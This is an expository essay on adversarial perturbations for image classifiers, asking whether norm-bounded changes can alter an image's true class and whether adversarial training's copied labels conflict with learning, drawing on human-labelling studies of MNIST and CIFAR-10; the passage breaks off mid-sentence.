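# Whether Adversarial Perturbations Are Semantically Meaningful, and Whether Robustness to Them Conflicts with Learning

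## Small perturbations, adversarial training and the argument for a conflict

An image classifier assigns a picture one label from a fixed set, such as "cat" or "truck". An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the picture, computed to make the classifier return a wrong label. Researchers have mostly treated these perturbations as evidence of a fault in the classifier, because the altered picture usually looks the same to a person as the original. The most widely used remedy, adversarial training, teaches a model to give the original label to every slightly altered version of a picture. Researchers disagree about whether the original label is always correct for the altered versions, and about what a model fails to learn if it is sometimes wrong.

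Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, discovered adversarial perturbations by holding a trained network f fixed and searching for the smallest change r to a picture x that made f(x + r) a wrong label of their choosing. They got AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, to label a set of unrelated pictures "ostrich" with an average distortion of about 0.0065 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. Random noise does far less damage. A classifier still got 51% of handwritten digits right when noise had made them hardly readable, while much fainter perturbations aimed at a particular classifier reduced its accuracy to 0%. Many of the altered pictures also fooled other networks, including some trained on entirely different images.

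Szegedy and colleagues expected a good network to resist such changes because a "small perturbation cannot change the object category of an image". Later in the same paper they make a weaker claim, that imperceptibly tiny changes do not *normally* change the class. Much of the dispute is about whether a small perturbation can ever change the object category.

### The size of a perturbation

"Small" needs a measure. Take a picture of four pixels with brightness 0.2, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, and a toy classifier that adds the first and third, subtracts the second and fourth, and answers A if the total is positive and B otherwise. The total is −0.2, so the answer is B. Here are two changes that each bring the total to +0.2 and flip the answer to A:

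| Change | ℓ0 | ℓ2 | ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the first and third pixels by 0.1, lower the others by 0.1 | 4 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Raise the first pixel by 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The columns are the three norms in common use. The ℓ0 norm counts the pixels that change, the ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between the two pictures, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. Which of the two changes is smaller depends on the norm. For a given norm and bound ε, the norm ball around a picture is the set of all pictures within distance ε of it. The ℓ∞ ball is a box, in which all pixels may change at once, each by up to ε.

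That last freedom matters a lot in large pictures. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that if a classifier weighs n pixels with an average weight of m, a perturbation that moves each pixel by ε in the worst direction shifts the total by εmn. In the toy example the shift is 0.4. With 784 pixels and the same weights it would be 78.4, even though the ℓ∞ size is still 0.1. They argued that deep networks behave linearly enough for the same thing to happen, and used this idea to design an attack called the fast gradient sign method. The attack finds whether brightening or darkening each pixel raises the model's error, then moves every pixel by ε in that direction. With ε = 0.25, one of their digit classifiers got 89.4% of the perturbed images wrong.

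Three datasets carry most of the research, each with a customary ℓ∞ bound:

- MNIST consists of handwritten digits, 28 by 28 pixels in grey. The usual bound is 0.3.
- CIFAR-10 consists of colour photographs, 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck). The usual bound is 8/255, about 0.03.
- ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs, most often used with a thousand classes. The usual bound is 4/255.

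The fractions come from the way computers store pictures, with 256 brightness levels spaced 1/255 apart. Goodfellow and colleagues justified very small bounds by arguing that a change of less than one level is lost when a camera or file rounds it off, so a classifier should not respond to it. That argument does not cover the customary bounds, which allow shifts of four levels on ImageNet, eight on CIFAR-10 and about 76 on MNIST. For MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues argued instead that each pixel roughly records "ink" or "no ink", so people can still read a digit after a considerable shift. Any bound above 0.5 is too large, because it lets an attacker turn any picture into a uniform grey square, which has no correct label.

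*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the standard public leaderboard for robust models, took its perturbation bounds from earlier literature, where researchers had chosen them so that the true label "should stay the same". Whether the bounds achieve that aim is an empirical question.

### Adversarial training and the label it reuses

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the average loss L(θ, x, y) small, where y is the label of picture x and the loss is a number that grows as the model's answer departs from y. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put an attacker inside that formula:

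$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

The inner part of the formula finds the perturbation δ within the bound that makes the loss as large as possible, and the outer part finds the parameters that make this worst-case loss small on average. If the loss is small for the worst perturbation, it is small for every other perturbation within the bound, so Mądry and colleagues could present a low value of the formula as a guarantee against every allowed attack.

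Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so in practice an algorithm called projected gradient descent (PGD) searches for it. One step looks like this:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

For each pixel, the gradient gives the direction that raises the loss. The algorithm moves the pixel by a fixed step α in that direction, and the projection Π pulls it back if it has left the ball. Suppose a pixel in a CIFAR-10 picture has brightness level 100, the bound is 8 levels and the step is 2. The search starts at a random point in the ball, say with this pixel at 105. If the gradient is positive, the first step takes it to 107. The next would take it to 109, which is outside the permitted range of 92 to 108, so the projection sets it to 108. Every other pixel moves at the same time. Mądry and colleagues took seven such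 steps for each picture on CIFAR-10, and 40 steps of 0.01 on MNIST. Then they updated the network to lower its loss on the perturbed pictures and went on to the next batch. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate that a training iteration with the now common ten steps takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

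In the loss, the picture has become x + δ, but the label is still y, which somebody gave to x. No person labels the perturbed picture. Goodfellow and colleagues noticed this early on and described adversarial training as a kind of learning in which a rule that "copies labels from nearby points" replaces the human labeller. They did not treat this as a problem, and it would hardly be one when the bound on the perturbation is as small as one brightness level.

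Evaluation also treats the original picture's label as correct for its perturbed versions. Researchers report two figures for a model. Clean accuracy is the share of unperturbed test pictures it labels correctly. Robust accuracy is, strictly, the share it labels correctly under every perturbation in the ball. As Croce and colleagues explain, computing this exactly is intractable in general. Attacks give an upper bound, because a model that labels a picture correctly under one attack may still mislabel it under a better one.

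Defences have often seemed more robust than they were because they were tested with weak attacks. To fix this, Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, built AutoAttack, which is now the standard test. It combines four attacks: two versions of PGD that set the step size automatically and maximise different losses, one that looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer, and one that uses random search instead of gradients. The model fails on an image if any of the four succeeds. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without random components and found that robust accuracy was below the published figure for all but one, and by more than ten points for 13. One MNIST model had a robust accuracy of zero, compared with the 64.25% originally claimed.

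The table shows the most robust MNIST model from that 2020 comparison. For CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, it shows the most robust models from *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), a survey of the 186 robust models on RobustBench, the newest of which is from 2024.

| Dataset | ℓ∞ bound | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy (AutoAttack) | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 98.38% | 93.96% | Croce and Hein |
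| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | Bunzel |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | Bunzel |

Robust models also do worse on ordinary pictures. Bunzel compared them with standard models of exactly the same architecture, where these were available, and found that the robust models' clean accuracy was lower by an average of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. These differences are rough estimates of the accuracy lost to robustness, because the paired models did not always share a training recipe or training data. A network that is too small, too few training pictures, or wrong labels inside the perturbation ball could each produce such a gap, and the figures don't identify the cause.

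### The four premises

The suspicion about wrong labels is the core of an argument that Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, worked out in detail. Here it is in a slightly wider form, which also covers perturbations that leave the class alone but contain evidence about it:

1. Some perturbations within the bound change the true class of the picture, or carry information about the class.
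2. Adversarial training demands the original label throughout the norm ball.
3. So adversarial training teaches wrong answers, or the neglect of useful information.
4. So it impairs learning of the target function, the mapping from pictures to true classes that the model was meant to learn.

The opening premise contains two claims that need separate evidence. The first is that a small perturbation can change an image's true class. Tramèr and colleagues show an MNIST "3" that becomes a "5" when 20 pixels change, which is within a commonly used ℓ0 bound. A critic could answer that such cases are confined to one norm or one easy dataset, and that at the customary ℓ∞ bounds the nearest picture of another class is nearly always outside the ball. Human labellers would have to settle this, and the answer depends on what "true class" and "semantically meaningful" are taken to mean. The second claim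 is that perturbations carry information about class. It is weaker, because a perturbed cat may remain a cat to every viewer and still contain a faint pattern that goes with dogs across the dataset. Evidence that perturbations only exploit quirks of a particular network, and don't help predict the class of new pictures, would refute this claim. The finding that perturbations transfer between networks makes that objection harder to defend, although networks could share quirks.

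Adversarial training requires the model to keep the original label throughout the ball, because y in the training formula does not vary with δ. The formula could instead require the true label of each point in the ball, which would replace constant-in-the-ball robustness with exact-in-the-ball robustness, but someone or something would have to supply the new labels. Training also does not always achieve what it requires. Even the best CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's survey fails to keep the original label on about a quarter of test pictures, and some of those failures might occur where the label ought to change. But PGD searches for the points where the original label fits the model's answer worst. For a model that has already learned the classes fairly well, a picture that has really become a "5" is such a point, so one would expect the search to move towards any class-changing perturbations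 that exist within the bound.

How much harm wrong labels do depends on how often they occur. A few mislabelled "5"s among thousands of correctly labelled ones may not change what the model learns about 5s, so someone could accept the argument so far and still deny that the model learns anything false in practice. They could also deny that the information the model neglects is useful. The faint dog pattern may be redundant, because the ears and snout already identify the dog. It may also be something the model should ignore, depending on what the model is for. If the target function is whatever a panel of people would answer, and people cannot see the pattern, then a model that ignores it may have moved closer to the target even as its accuracy on the dataset falls.

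The argument's conclusion concerns the net effect of adversarial training, which can help learning as well as harm it. In the experiments of Goodfellow and colleagues, it lowered an MNIST network's error on clean test digits from 0.94% to 0.84%, and a larger network trained this way averaged 0.78%. They used ε = 0.25, close to the later customary bound of 0.3, though with the weaker single-step attack. So, judging by clean accuracy, a conflict is not inevitable on every dataset and with every method. But clean accuracy covers only unperturbed test pictures, while the target function also assigns a class to the "3" that has turned into a "5". A model could classify almost all the clean pictures correctly and still be wrong about that one. Where clean accuracy does fall, as it does on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the fall supports the argument only if it was caused by the copied labels or the neglected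 information, rather than by the difficulty of fitting a function that has to stay constant over so many boxes.

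## What "true class" and "semantically meaningful" mean

To show that a copied label is wrong, one needs some other way of deciding the true class of a perturbed picture. Suppose a dataset contains a blurred photograph of a small animal with the label "cat". Of 100 people who see a perturbed version, 60 call it a cat and 40 call it a dog. There are four candidates for its true class:

- the label of the original picture, here "cat", which is what adversarial training uses;
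- the majority judgement of people, also "cat";
- the most probable label under the data distribution, meaning the class that would most often accompany this exact picture if the process that produced the dataset went on for ever;
- a label distribution, such as 60% cat and 40% dog, in place of a single class.

Tramèr and colleagues formalise human judgement as a *labelling oracle*, a function that takes any picture and returns either a class or, for pictures that nobody can label, "garbage". In their experiments a group of people served as the oracle, and they counted a picture's class as changed only if at least 70% of the group agreed on the same new class.

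The four candidates agree on most ordinary photographs. The table compares them on the blurred animal and two harder cases. In the first, a perturbation has turned a cat picture into a uniform grey square. In the second, someone has edited a "3" into a clear but off-centre "5", although the dataset contains only centred digits.

| Candidate | Blurred animal | Grey square | Off-centre 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
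| Label of the original | cat | cat | 3 |
| Majority of people | cat (no answer if 70% must agree) | garbage | 5 |
| Most probable label in the data | may be cat or dog | undefined if it never occurs | undefined |
| Distribution of people's labels | 60% cat, 40% dog | no clear favourite | nearly all 5 |

The original image's label is a convenient choice of true class because it always exists, but it depends on where a picture came from rather than what it shows. If the norm balls around a cat picture and a dog picture overlap, a picture in the overlap has both labels. This definition also rules out class-changing perturbations, whose existence is the question in dispute.

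The most probable label can differ from the majority judgement even on a picture that does occur in the data. Suppose 60% of the pictures that look like the blurred animal show cats and the rest show dogs, and that 90% of the dog pictures but only 10% of the cat pictures came from a camera that leaves a stripe too faint for anyone to see. If the blurred picture has the stripe, the odds that its label in the dataset is "dog" are 0.4 × 0.9 to 0.6 × 0.1, or six to one.

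Tramèr and colleagues claim a more extreme disagreement. They construct a dataset on which, they argue, the most accurate possible classifier nearly always agrees with the oracle, but never does after a tiny perturbation. The construction doesn't seem to support this, because its labels depend only on the one feature that the oracle reads, plus random labelling errors. The most accurate classifier would therefore use that feature alone, and a tiny perturbation cannot reverse it. The most accurate classifier and the oracle can disagree only if the feature that people rely on is itself unreliable, as it is in the blurred picture.

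A bigger difficulty is that the data distribution may not define a most probable label for perturbed pictures, which are the ones in dispute. Tramèr and colleagues point out that people agree on labels for many inputs that have zero probability in the data, and that adversarial examples may never arise naturally. Adding perturbed pictures to the data doesn't help if their labels are copied from the original pictures, because the copied label then becomes the most probable one, whatever people see.

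Label distributions keep information that a single label loses. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, collected about 51 human judgements for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures. Networks trained on the resulting distributions reached 84.5% accuracy on other CIFAR-10 pictures, compared with 83.5% for networks trained on single labels. The gain was larger, from 49.4% to 51.4%, on pictures less like the training data. But for most unperturbed pictures, the choice between a distribution and a single label hardly matters. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) used the same judgements to score how poorly each dataset label matches people's answers, and more than 80% of the pictures scored below 0.1.

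Peterson and colleagues gave their participants ten buttons, one for each class, and no way to answer "none of these". The resulting distribution cannot distinguish a picture that might be any of the ten classes from one that shows none of them. It also records what people think they see, and the share who answer "cat" can differ from how often such pictures really show a cat.

For digits and everyday photographs, the most sensible authority on the true class is a panel of people who can also label an image as garbage, since the classifier is supposed to do what people do. A panel would be a poor authority for tumour scans, where a biopsy can show that every viewer is wrong. The panel also needs a threshold for agreement. If it is 70%, a perturbation counts as changing the true class when 71% of the panel choose the new class, but not when 69% do.

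Tramèr and colleagues don't count a perturbation as class-changing if it only makes a picture unreadable, so that the right answer is "garbage". A model that still answers "cat" for the grey square therefore makes no invariance error. If the model changes its answer and the square lies within the bound, the usual definition counts this as a sensitivity error, even though "cat" is no better than any other answer.

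### Three senses of "meaningful"

A perturbation can be semantically meaningful in three senses. It can change the true class. It can sway human judgement, for instance by making some people doubt that they see a cat. Or it can help predict a class, because the pattern it adds is more common in some classes than in others in the data. People who argue about whether perturbations are meaningful often use different senses, and evidence for one sense isn't automatically evidence for another.

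A picture's true class can change without changing how people judge the picture, and without the changed pixel helping to predict the class. For example, each picture in a set might have 784 black or white pixels, each set by a coin toss, with the true class being whether the number of black pixels is odd or even. Flipping one pixel always changes the class, but nobody looking at the picture would judge it differently. The pixel's new value doesn't help predict the class either, because any given pixel is black in half of the odd pictures and half of the even ones.

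The example works because the class is determined by counting rather than by looking. When the oracle is a panel of people, a perturbation that changes the class changes human judgement by definition, but it doesn't necessarily carry predictive information. Erasing the top of a handwritten "9" may lead people to read it as a "4" with an open top. If every "4" in the dataset has a closed top, the open top doesn't predict "4" there.

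Human judgement can also shift without a change of class. If a light haze reduces the share of people who answer "cat" from 95% to 80%, the majority answer is still "cat". If the haze is equally common in pictures of every class, it doesn't help predict the class.

The camera stripe shows that information can predict a class without having either of the other effects. Adding a stripe one brightness level deep to a clear picture of a cat doesn't change people's answers or the true class. But a model trained on the dataset could use the stripe to predict "dog", and would often be right. The stripe is a non-robust feature because an equally faint perturbation can remove it.

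Of these three effects, only a class change makes a copied label false.

### Converting between norms

The word "small" hides large differences between studies, partly because they use different norms. Let pixel values run from 0 to 1. If a perturbation moves each of n values by ε, its ℓ2 size is the square root of n times ε², which is ε√n. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 values, and √3,072 is about 55.43. Multiplying by 8/255 gives 1.74. The same calculation for each dataset's customary bound gives:

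| Dataset | Values per picture | ℓ∞ bound | Largest ℓ2 size the bound allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.3 | 8.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 8/255 | 1.74 |
| ImageNet, at 224 × 224 pixels | 150,528 | 4/255 | 6.09 |

Conversely, dividing an ℓ2 size by √n gives the root mean square change per value. For an ImageNet picture, an ℓ2 size of 30 gives 30/388, or about 0.077 (20/255), which is five times the usual ImageNet bound.

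The average also doesn't show where the change is. With an ℓ2 size of 30, the attacker could turn 900 values (30²) from black to white. That would repaint a patch of about 17 by 17 pixels, which the ℓ∞ bound of 4/255 would not allow.

### Why a norm is a poor measure of meaning

Tramèr and colleagues illustrate the problem with a photograph of a goldfinch. A change of ℓ2 size 19 replaces the bird with a pineapple, while random noise of the same size is, in their judgement, imperceptible. Adversarial training with a bound of at least 19 requires the model to call the pineapple a goldfinch, but if the bound is smaller, harmless noise just beyond it may still fool the model. They give a similar example in which a change of size 22 replaces a hermit crab with a strawberry. They expect this problem in any dataset with small objects, since covering a small object takes only a small ℓ2 change.

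They call this *distance-oracle misalignment*. A distance is aligned with the oracle if, for every picture x, every picture of the same class is closer to x than any picture of another class:

$$\mathrm{dist}(x, x_1) < \mathrm{dist}(x, x_2) \quad \text{whenever } O(x_1) = O(x) \text{ and } O(x_2) \neq O(x)$$

Here O is the labelling oracle. The distance is misaligned if even one trio of pictures breaks the rule.

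Their Lemma 4 states that constructing an aligned distance is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly. Someone with such a distance could keep one labelled example of each class and give every new picture the label of the nearest example. Alignment guarantees that the nearest example is from the right class, so this classifier would never be wrong. Conversely, someone with a perfect classifier could set the distance between two pictures to 0 if they have the same class and 1 if they don't, and that distance would be aligned.

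The lemma rules out a perfect measure of meaning, but it is a weaker objection to adversarial training than it may seem. Alignment is very demanding because it requires every cat, whatever its colour or pose, to be closer to a given cat than any dog is. For the copied labels to be correct, it's enough that no picture of another class lies within ε of a training picture. A badly misaligned norm can meet this condition if ε is small enough. But with a very small ε, the model gets no protection against larger changes that also don't change the class.

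How small a perturbation must be to preserve the true class depends on the norm. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) gives the example of an MNIST "7" and "9" whose ℓ2 distance is only 3.21. The customary ℓ∞ bound of 0.3 allows ℓ2 changes of up to 8.4, more than twice that distance, and many of them look like noise on an unchanged digit. But at least one pixel differs by 0.996 between the "7" and the "9", so neither is in the other's ℓ∞ ball. This favors the ℓ∞ norm on MNIST, though it only shows that one real digit is outside the ball, and an attacker could draw another that is inside it.

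*On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018) examines whether a small Lp distance between two pictures is necessary or sufficient for them to look alike, and shows that it isn't necessary. Slightly rotating or shifting a CIFAR-10 picture leaves it looking much the same, but in the paper's examples it changes at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values and produces an ℓ2 distance of at least 15.83.

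To test sufficiency, they showed pictures to 399 people. Some saw unaltered pictures, others saw pictures altered to fool a network, and the rest saw pictures altered to mislead people as well. Within each study the two kinds of alteration were of about the same size. For MNIST, a member of the team edited the digits by hand. For CIFAR-10, an algorithm searched for perturbations that fooled the network while reducing the picture's structural similarity (SSIM) to the original, a standard measure based on local brightness, contrast and structure. The table shows how often people chose the correct original label:

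| Size of the change | Unaltered | Altered to fool the network | Altered to mislead people too |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ0, 4–5% of pixels (MNIST) | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| ℓ2 of 6 (CIFAR-10) | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| ℓ∞ of 0.1 (CIFAR-10) | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The MNIST result is strong evidence of class change, because people were confident in their new answers, rating their confidence at 4.19 out of 5 on average. On CIFAR-10, their confidence fell from over 4 on the unaltered pictures to about 3 on the misleading ones. They had to choose one of ten classes, so some of the errors were probably guesses about pictures that a panel would have rejected if given a garbage option. The CIFAR-10 changes were also large by current standards. An ℓ∞ size of 0.1 is about 25 brightness levels, three times the customary bound, and an ℓ2 size of 6 averages about 28 levels. Sharif and colleagues accept that lower limits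 might make it impossible to fool people.

No norm correctly predicts even whether people will notice a change. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) asked people to strengthen a perturbation until they could just see it, and analysed the answers of the 42 participants who passed their attention checks. On a photograph of a cat, changes to 288 red values became noticeable at a median of 62 brightness levels when the values were scattered over the picture, and at 37 when they were around the eyes. At equal strength, these two perturbations have the same size under every p-norm, so no p-norm can explain the difference. Structural similarity failed similar tests, as did the distance between the two pictures' representations in the last hidden layer of a network.

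### Perceptual distances

An obvious reply is to replace the norm with a better distance. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi, 2020) used LPIPS, which compares two pictures by the activations they produce in an image network. LPIPS rescales the activations in every layer, joins them into one list for each picture, and takes the ℓ2 distance between the lists.

To check LPIPS against human perception, they showed people an original and a perturbed picture for a second each and asked whether the two were the same. Across seven types of attack at three strengths, average LPIPS distance correlated at 0.94 with the share of pairs that people called different. This is a correlation between averages, so LPIPS could still be quite wrong about individual pictures.

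Laidlaw and colleagues then did adversarial training with an LPIPS bound instead of a norm bound. They tested on a 100-class subset of ImageNet with five other types of attack, none of which their best model had trained on. That model withstood all five on 32.5% of images, compared with 12.3% after ℓ2 training and 0.5% after ℓ∞ training. Its accuracy on clean images was 72.6%, while a standard model's was 89.1%.

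Their experiment tested whether people notice a change, not whether the class changes. If people can't tell two pictures apart, they will give them the same label, except perhaps at the edge of a class. Copying labels within a ball that contained only imperceptible changes would therefore be almost entirely safe, but such a ball would also leave out many visible changes that don't affect the class, such as a sticker on the wall behind the cat.

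It is less certain whether LPIPS can define such a ball. In *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, Ghildyal and Liu (2023) took sets of three pictures, an original and two distorted versions, for which everyone asked had agreed on which version was closer to the original. They then perturbed the closer version, too faintly for people to notice, until its measured distance from the original was greater than the other version's. This worked on every perceptual distance they tested, including LPIPS. LPIPS can therefore greatly exaggerate an invisible change, so an LPIPS ball may leave out perturbations it should contain. A small LPIPS distance between pictures of different classes would be a worse error for copied labels, but they did not test for it.

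Some researchers have tried to make perceptual distances robust. *R-LPIPS* (2023) applies adversarial training to LPIPS, which makes it harder to attack but gives no guarantee. *LipSim* (Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) builds a distance on networks whose output can never move further than their input does, measured in ℓ2. This provably limits how much a small perturbation can change the distance. But the guarantee holds only within an ℓ2 ball around each picture, so it still depends on a pixel norm.

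## Do perturbations within common bounds change the class?

Researchers have directly tested how often the original label becomes false by perturbing MNIST and CIFAR-10 pictures within a bound and asking people what they now see. Other researchers have measured the distances between classes in the data and concluded that the usual bounds are well below them. Both sets of results can be right, because the norm ball around a picture can contain images of another class that are not in the dataset.

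### Turning one digit into another

*Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2019) presents an algorithm that searches for the smallest change that will make people read a handwritten digit as a different digit. Unlike PGD, the algorithm isn't designed to fool a classifier. The same five researchers extended the experiment in the paper by Tramèr and colleagues (2020).

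The ℓ0 version limits the number of pixels that change. Given a picture of an "8", it works as follows:

1. It takes the training pictures of other digits and makes many variants of each, rotated by up to 20 degrees, shifted by up to 6 pixels, sheared by up to 20% or resized by up to 50%. Changes like these should not affect which digit people see.
2. It picks the variant that differs from the "8" in the fewest pixels. In the papers' example this is a "3".
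3. It marks the pixels where the two pictures differ by more than half the brightness range, and sorts them into clusters.
4. It copies every possible combination of clusters from the "3" into the "8". Three clusters give eight candidates.
5. It scores the candidates with a generative network, which estimates how likely each one is as a picture of its new class, and keeps the best.

In the example, only one of the three clusters matters. Copying it turns the "8" into a "3", and copying another as well only adds ink at the bottom. Leaving out such unnecessary clusters halves the number of changed pixels on average. The successful perturbations changed a median of 25 of the 784 pixels, or about 3%.

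The ℓ∞ version can change every pixel, so it doesn't have to choose between clusters. It selects a target digit that resembles the original (a "1" always becomes a "7" or a "4") and moves each pixel towards the target by up to ε. On a scale where the background is 0 and full ink is 1, ε = 0.3 only fades an old stroke to 0.7 and only raises a new one to 0.3. With ε = 0.4, the values are 0.6 and 0.4. The result is therefore never a clean drawing of the new digit, and people have to classify an image with faint new strokes next to half-erased old ones.

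Forty people, whose 70% agreement on a new label counted as a change of class, each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. The unaltered digits gave raters almost no trouble: all of them agreed on 98 out of 100, and more than 90% agreed on each of the other two. One of the researchers also altered digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the bound. Tramèr and colleagues report these success rates:

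| Perturbation | Digits | Class changed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0% |
| ℓ0, by algorithm | 100 | 55% |
| ℓ∞ of 0.3, by algorithm | 100 | 21% |
| ℓ∞ of 0.3, by hand | 50 | 26% |
| ℓ∞ of 0.4, by algorithm | 100 | 37% |
| ℓ∞ of 0.4, by hand | 50 | 88% |

Two of these figures are probably too high by the 70% rule. Tramèr and colleagues write that the ℓ0 attack changed the label of 55 digits, that 34 kept their label and that raters reached no consensus on 18. These add up to 107, but there were only 100 digits. The earlier paper, by Jacobsen and colleagues, gives 48, 34 and 18 in its text, but its table gives 55% for changed digits. For the ℓ∞ bound of 0.3, its text gives 14 changed digits and its table gives 21%. Both papers also sort the digits by the raters' most common answer, and the higher figures probably come from that. If so, 14% of digits changed class at 0.3 by the stricter rule,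 and another 7% changed by a plurality.

The threshold matters because each digit had few raters. In the 2019 version, 40 people each made 50 judgements of altered digits. There were 200 of these digits, so each got about ten judgements, and one or two raters could decide whether a digit reached 70%.

Even so, these rates are best treated as minimums. A failed attempt shows only that the algorithm or the editor didn't find a picture of another class in the ball, not that there is none. At 0.4, a person with an image editor succeeded 88% of the time, against 37% for the algorithm. At 0.3, editing by hand hardly helped. This suggests that 0.3 is close to the point where people stop reading the faint strokes. The evidence is thin, though, because 26% of 50 digits is only 13 digits, which is compatible with a true rate from about 16% to 40%.

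Jacobsen and colleagues also found that some pairs of digits were much easier to attack than others, and concluded that setting one bound for the whole dataset may be difficult. A bound that is safe for a "0" may be too large for a "1", which needs only one extra stroke to become a "7".

MNIST results don't show whether perturbations within the CIFAR-10 bound of eight brightness levels can change the class, because the customary MNIST bound is by far the loosest. If the bounds were equal, one might expect perturbations to change the class more easily in photographs than in MNIST, where pixels are nearly all black or white and the classes look quite distinct.

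### What an attack does to small photographs

The best evidence for CIFAR-10 comes from Bartoldson and colleagues, who trained what was then the most robust model for perturbations bounded by 8/255. Under AutoAttack it still mislabelled 2,629 of the 10,000 test pictures. They showed these pictures to people to find out whether some no longer matched their labels.

Three members of the research team labelled all 2,629 attacked pictures with one of the ten classes and rated their confidence as low or high. They also labelled the original versions. GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model that accepts images, also labelled the attacked pictures and got 44% right, compared with an average of about 64% for the three people.

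Bartoldson and colleagues estimated how well people would do on the whole benchmark by assuming that people would correctly label all 7,371 pictures that the model had labelled correctly under attack. The average rater correctly labelled about 1,675 of the remaining pictures, which brings the total to 9,046 out of 10,000, or 90.46%. If this estimate is right, no model that labels the pictures as people do can score much above 90% on the benchmark.

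An average error rate doesn't say which pictures have lost their class, since anyone can misread a picture now and then. Bartoldson and colleagues therefore called a picture *valid* if at least two of the four raters gave the original label, or if one of the people gave it with high confidence. That left 727 invalid pictures. They called 39% of these *deceptive*, meaning that most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the model. The remaining invalid pictures were *ambiguous* and showed no clear object. In terms of the whole test set:

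| Result of the attack | Pictures | Share of test set |
|---|---|---|
| Model kept the original label; people did not see the picture | 7,371 | 73.7% |
| Model fooled, original class still recognisable | 1,902 | 19.0% |
| Model fooled, picture ambiguous | about 443 | 4.4% |
| Model fooled, picture deceptive | about 284 | 2.8% |

Only the deceptive pictures are evidence of a change from one class to another. In the published examples, the perturbations add features of a bird, a deer or a dog that the original clearly lacks. The label copied from the original is plainly false for such a picture, whereas copying the label to an ambiguous picture doesn't train a model to call a recognisable dog a horse.

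The 2.8% figure may be too high because some of the pictures were hard to classify even before the attack. The model's accuracy on clean pictures was 93.68%, so it had already mislabelled about 632 of the 2,629. People's accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked pictures than on the originals, apparently in percentage points, so they misread about 11% of the originals. The rule for validity uses only the answers to the attacked version, so a photograph of a cat that already looked like a dog to the model and to two of the people would count as deceptive even if the attack had changed nothing that mattered.

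Original pictures that were already hard to classify can't explain most of the effect, though. Average accuracy fell by 25 percentage points on 2,629 pictures, which is about 657 extra errors per person, or 6.6% of the test set. Each of the three people lost at least 21 points.

The 2.8% figure may also be too low. The raters never saw the 7,371 pictures on which the model kept the original label. If an attack turns a horse into a dog and the model still answers "horse", the benchmark counts the answer as correct. This study could not find these invariance errors, which are the ones most worth counting. The attack was also designed to fool the model, not to change what the raters saw. On MNIST, deliberate editing changed the class far more often than the algorithm did at 0.4, and someone who set out to turn CIFAR-10 horses into dogs might also change the class more often than AutoAttack did.

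The validity rule is lenient too. If two people confidently see a dog and the third confidently sees the original horse, the picture counts as a valid horse. The raters also knew from the web page's heading that the pictures were perturbed, so some may have looked past the obvious object for traces of the original one. This kind of knowledge can matter. In a preliminary test, telling GPT-4 that pictures might have been attacked improved its performance by about 5%.

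These errors shift the estimate in opposite directions, and three raters from one research group are too few to determine which is larger. Bartoldson and colleagues acknowledge the small number of raters and have put some of the pictures online as a quiz so that others can check them. They also attacked only one model. AutoAttack would produce different perturbations for a different network, and Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo found in 2023 that people are more easily misled when the attacked network is robust. The 2.8% comes from an unusually robust model and would probably be lower for a standard one, whose mistakes are easier to trigger with changes that people ignore.

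Finally, CIFAR-10 images are tiny. A horse's head may cover only a few dozen pixels, and a small change can make it look like a dog's. In larger photographs, more detail has to change before people see something else, but an attacker also has many more pixels to change. The CIFAR-10 result doesn't show which of these effects matters more.

False or doubtful labels can also arise during training. When Bartoldson and colleagues applied the weaker ten-step attack used in adversarial training to a picture of a horse, the result looked to people like either a dog or a horse. This single example doesn't show how often such labels arise.

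### A limit near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues had another reason to suspect the pictures. Before the human study they had tried to predict how robust CIFAR-10 models could become with more computation. They ran 238 training runs, varying the size of the model, the number of training pictures and the quality of those pictures, which came mostly from image generators. Then they fitted a *scaling law*, a formula that predicts the loss under attack from these quantities. For training pictures of perfect quality it is

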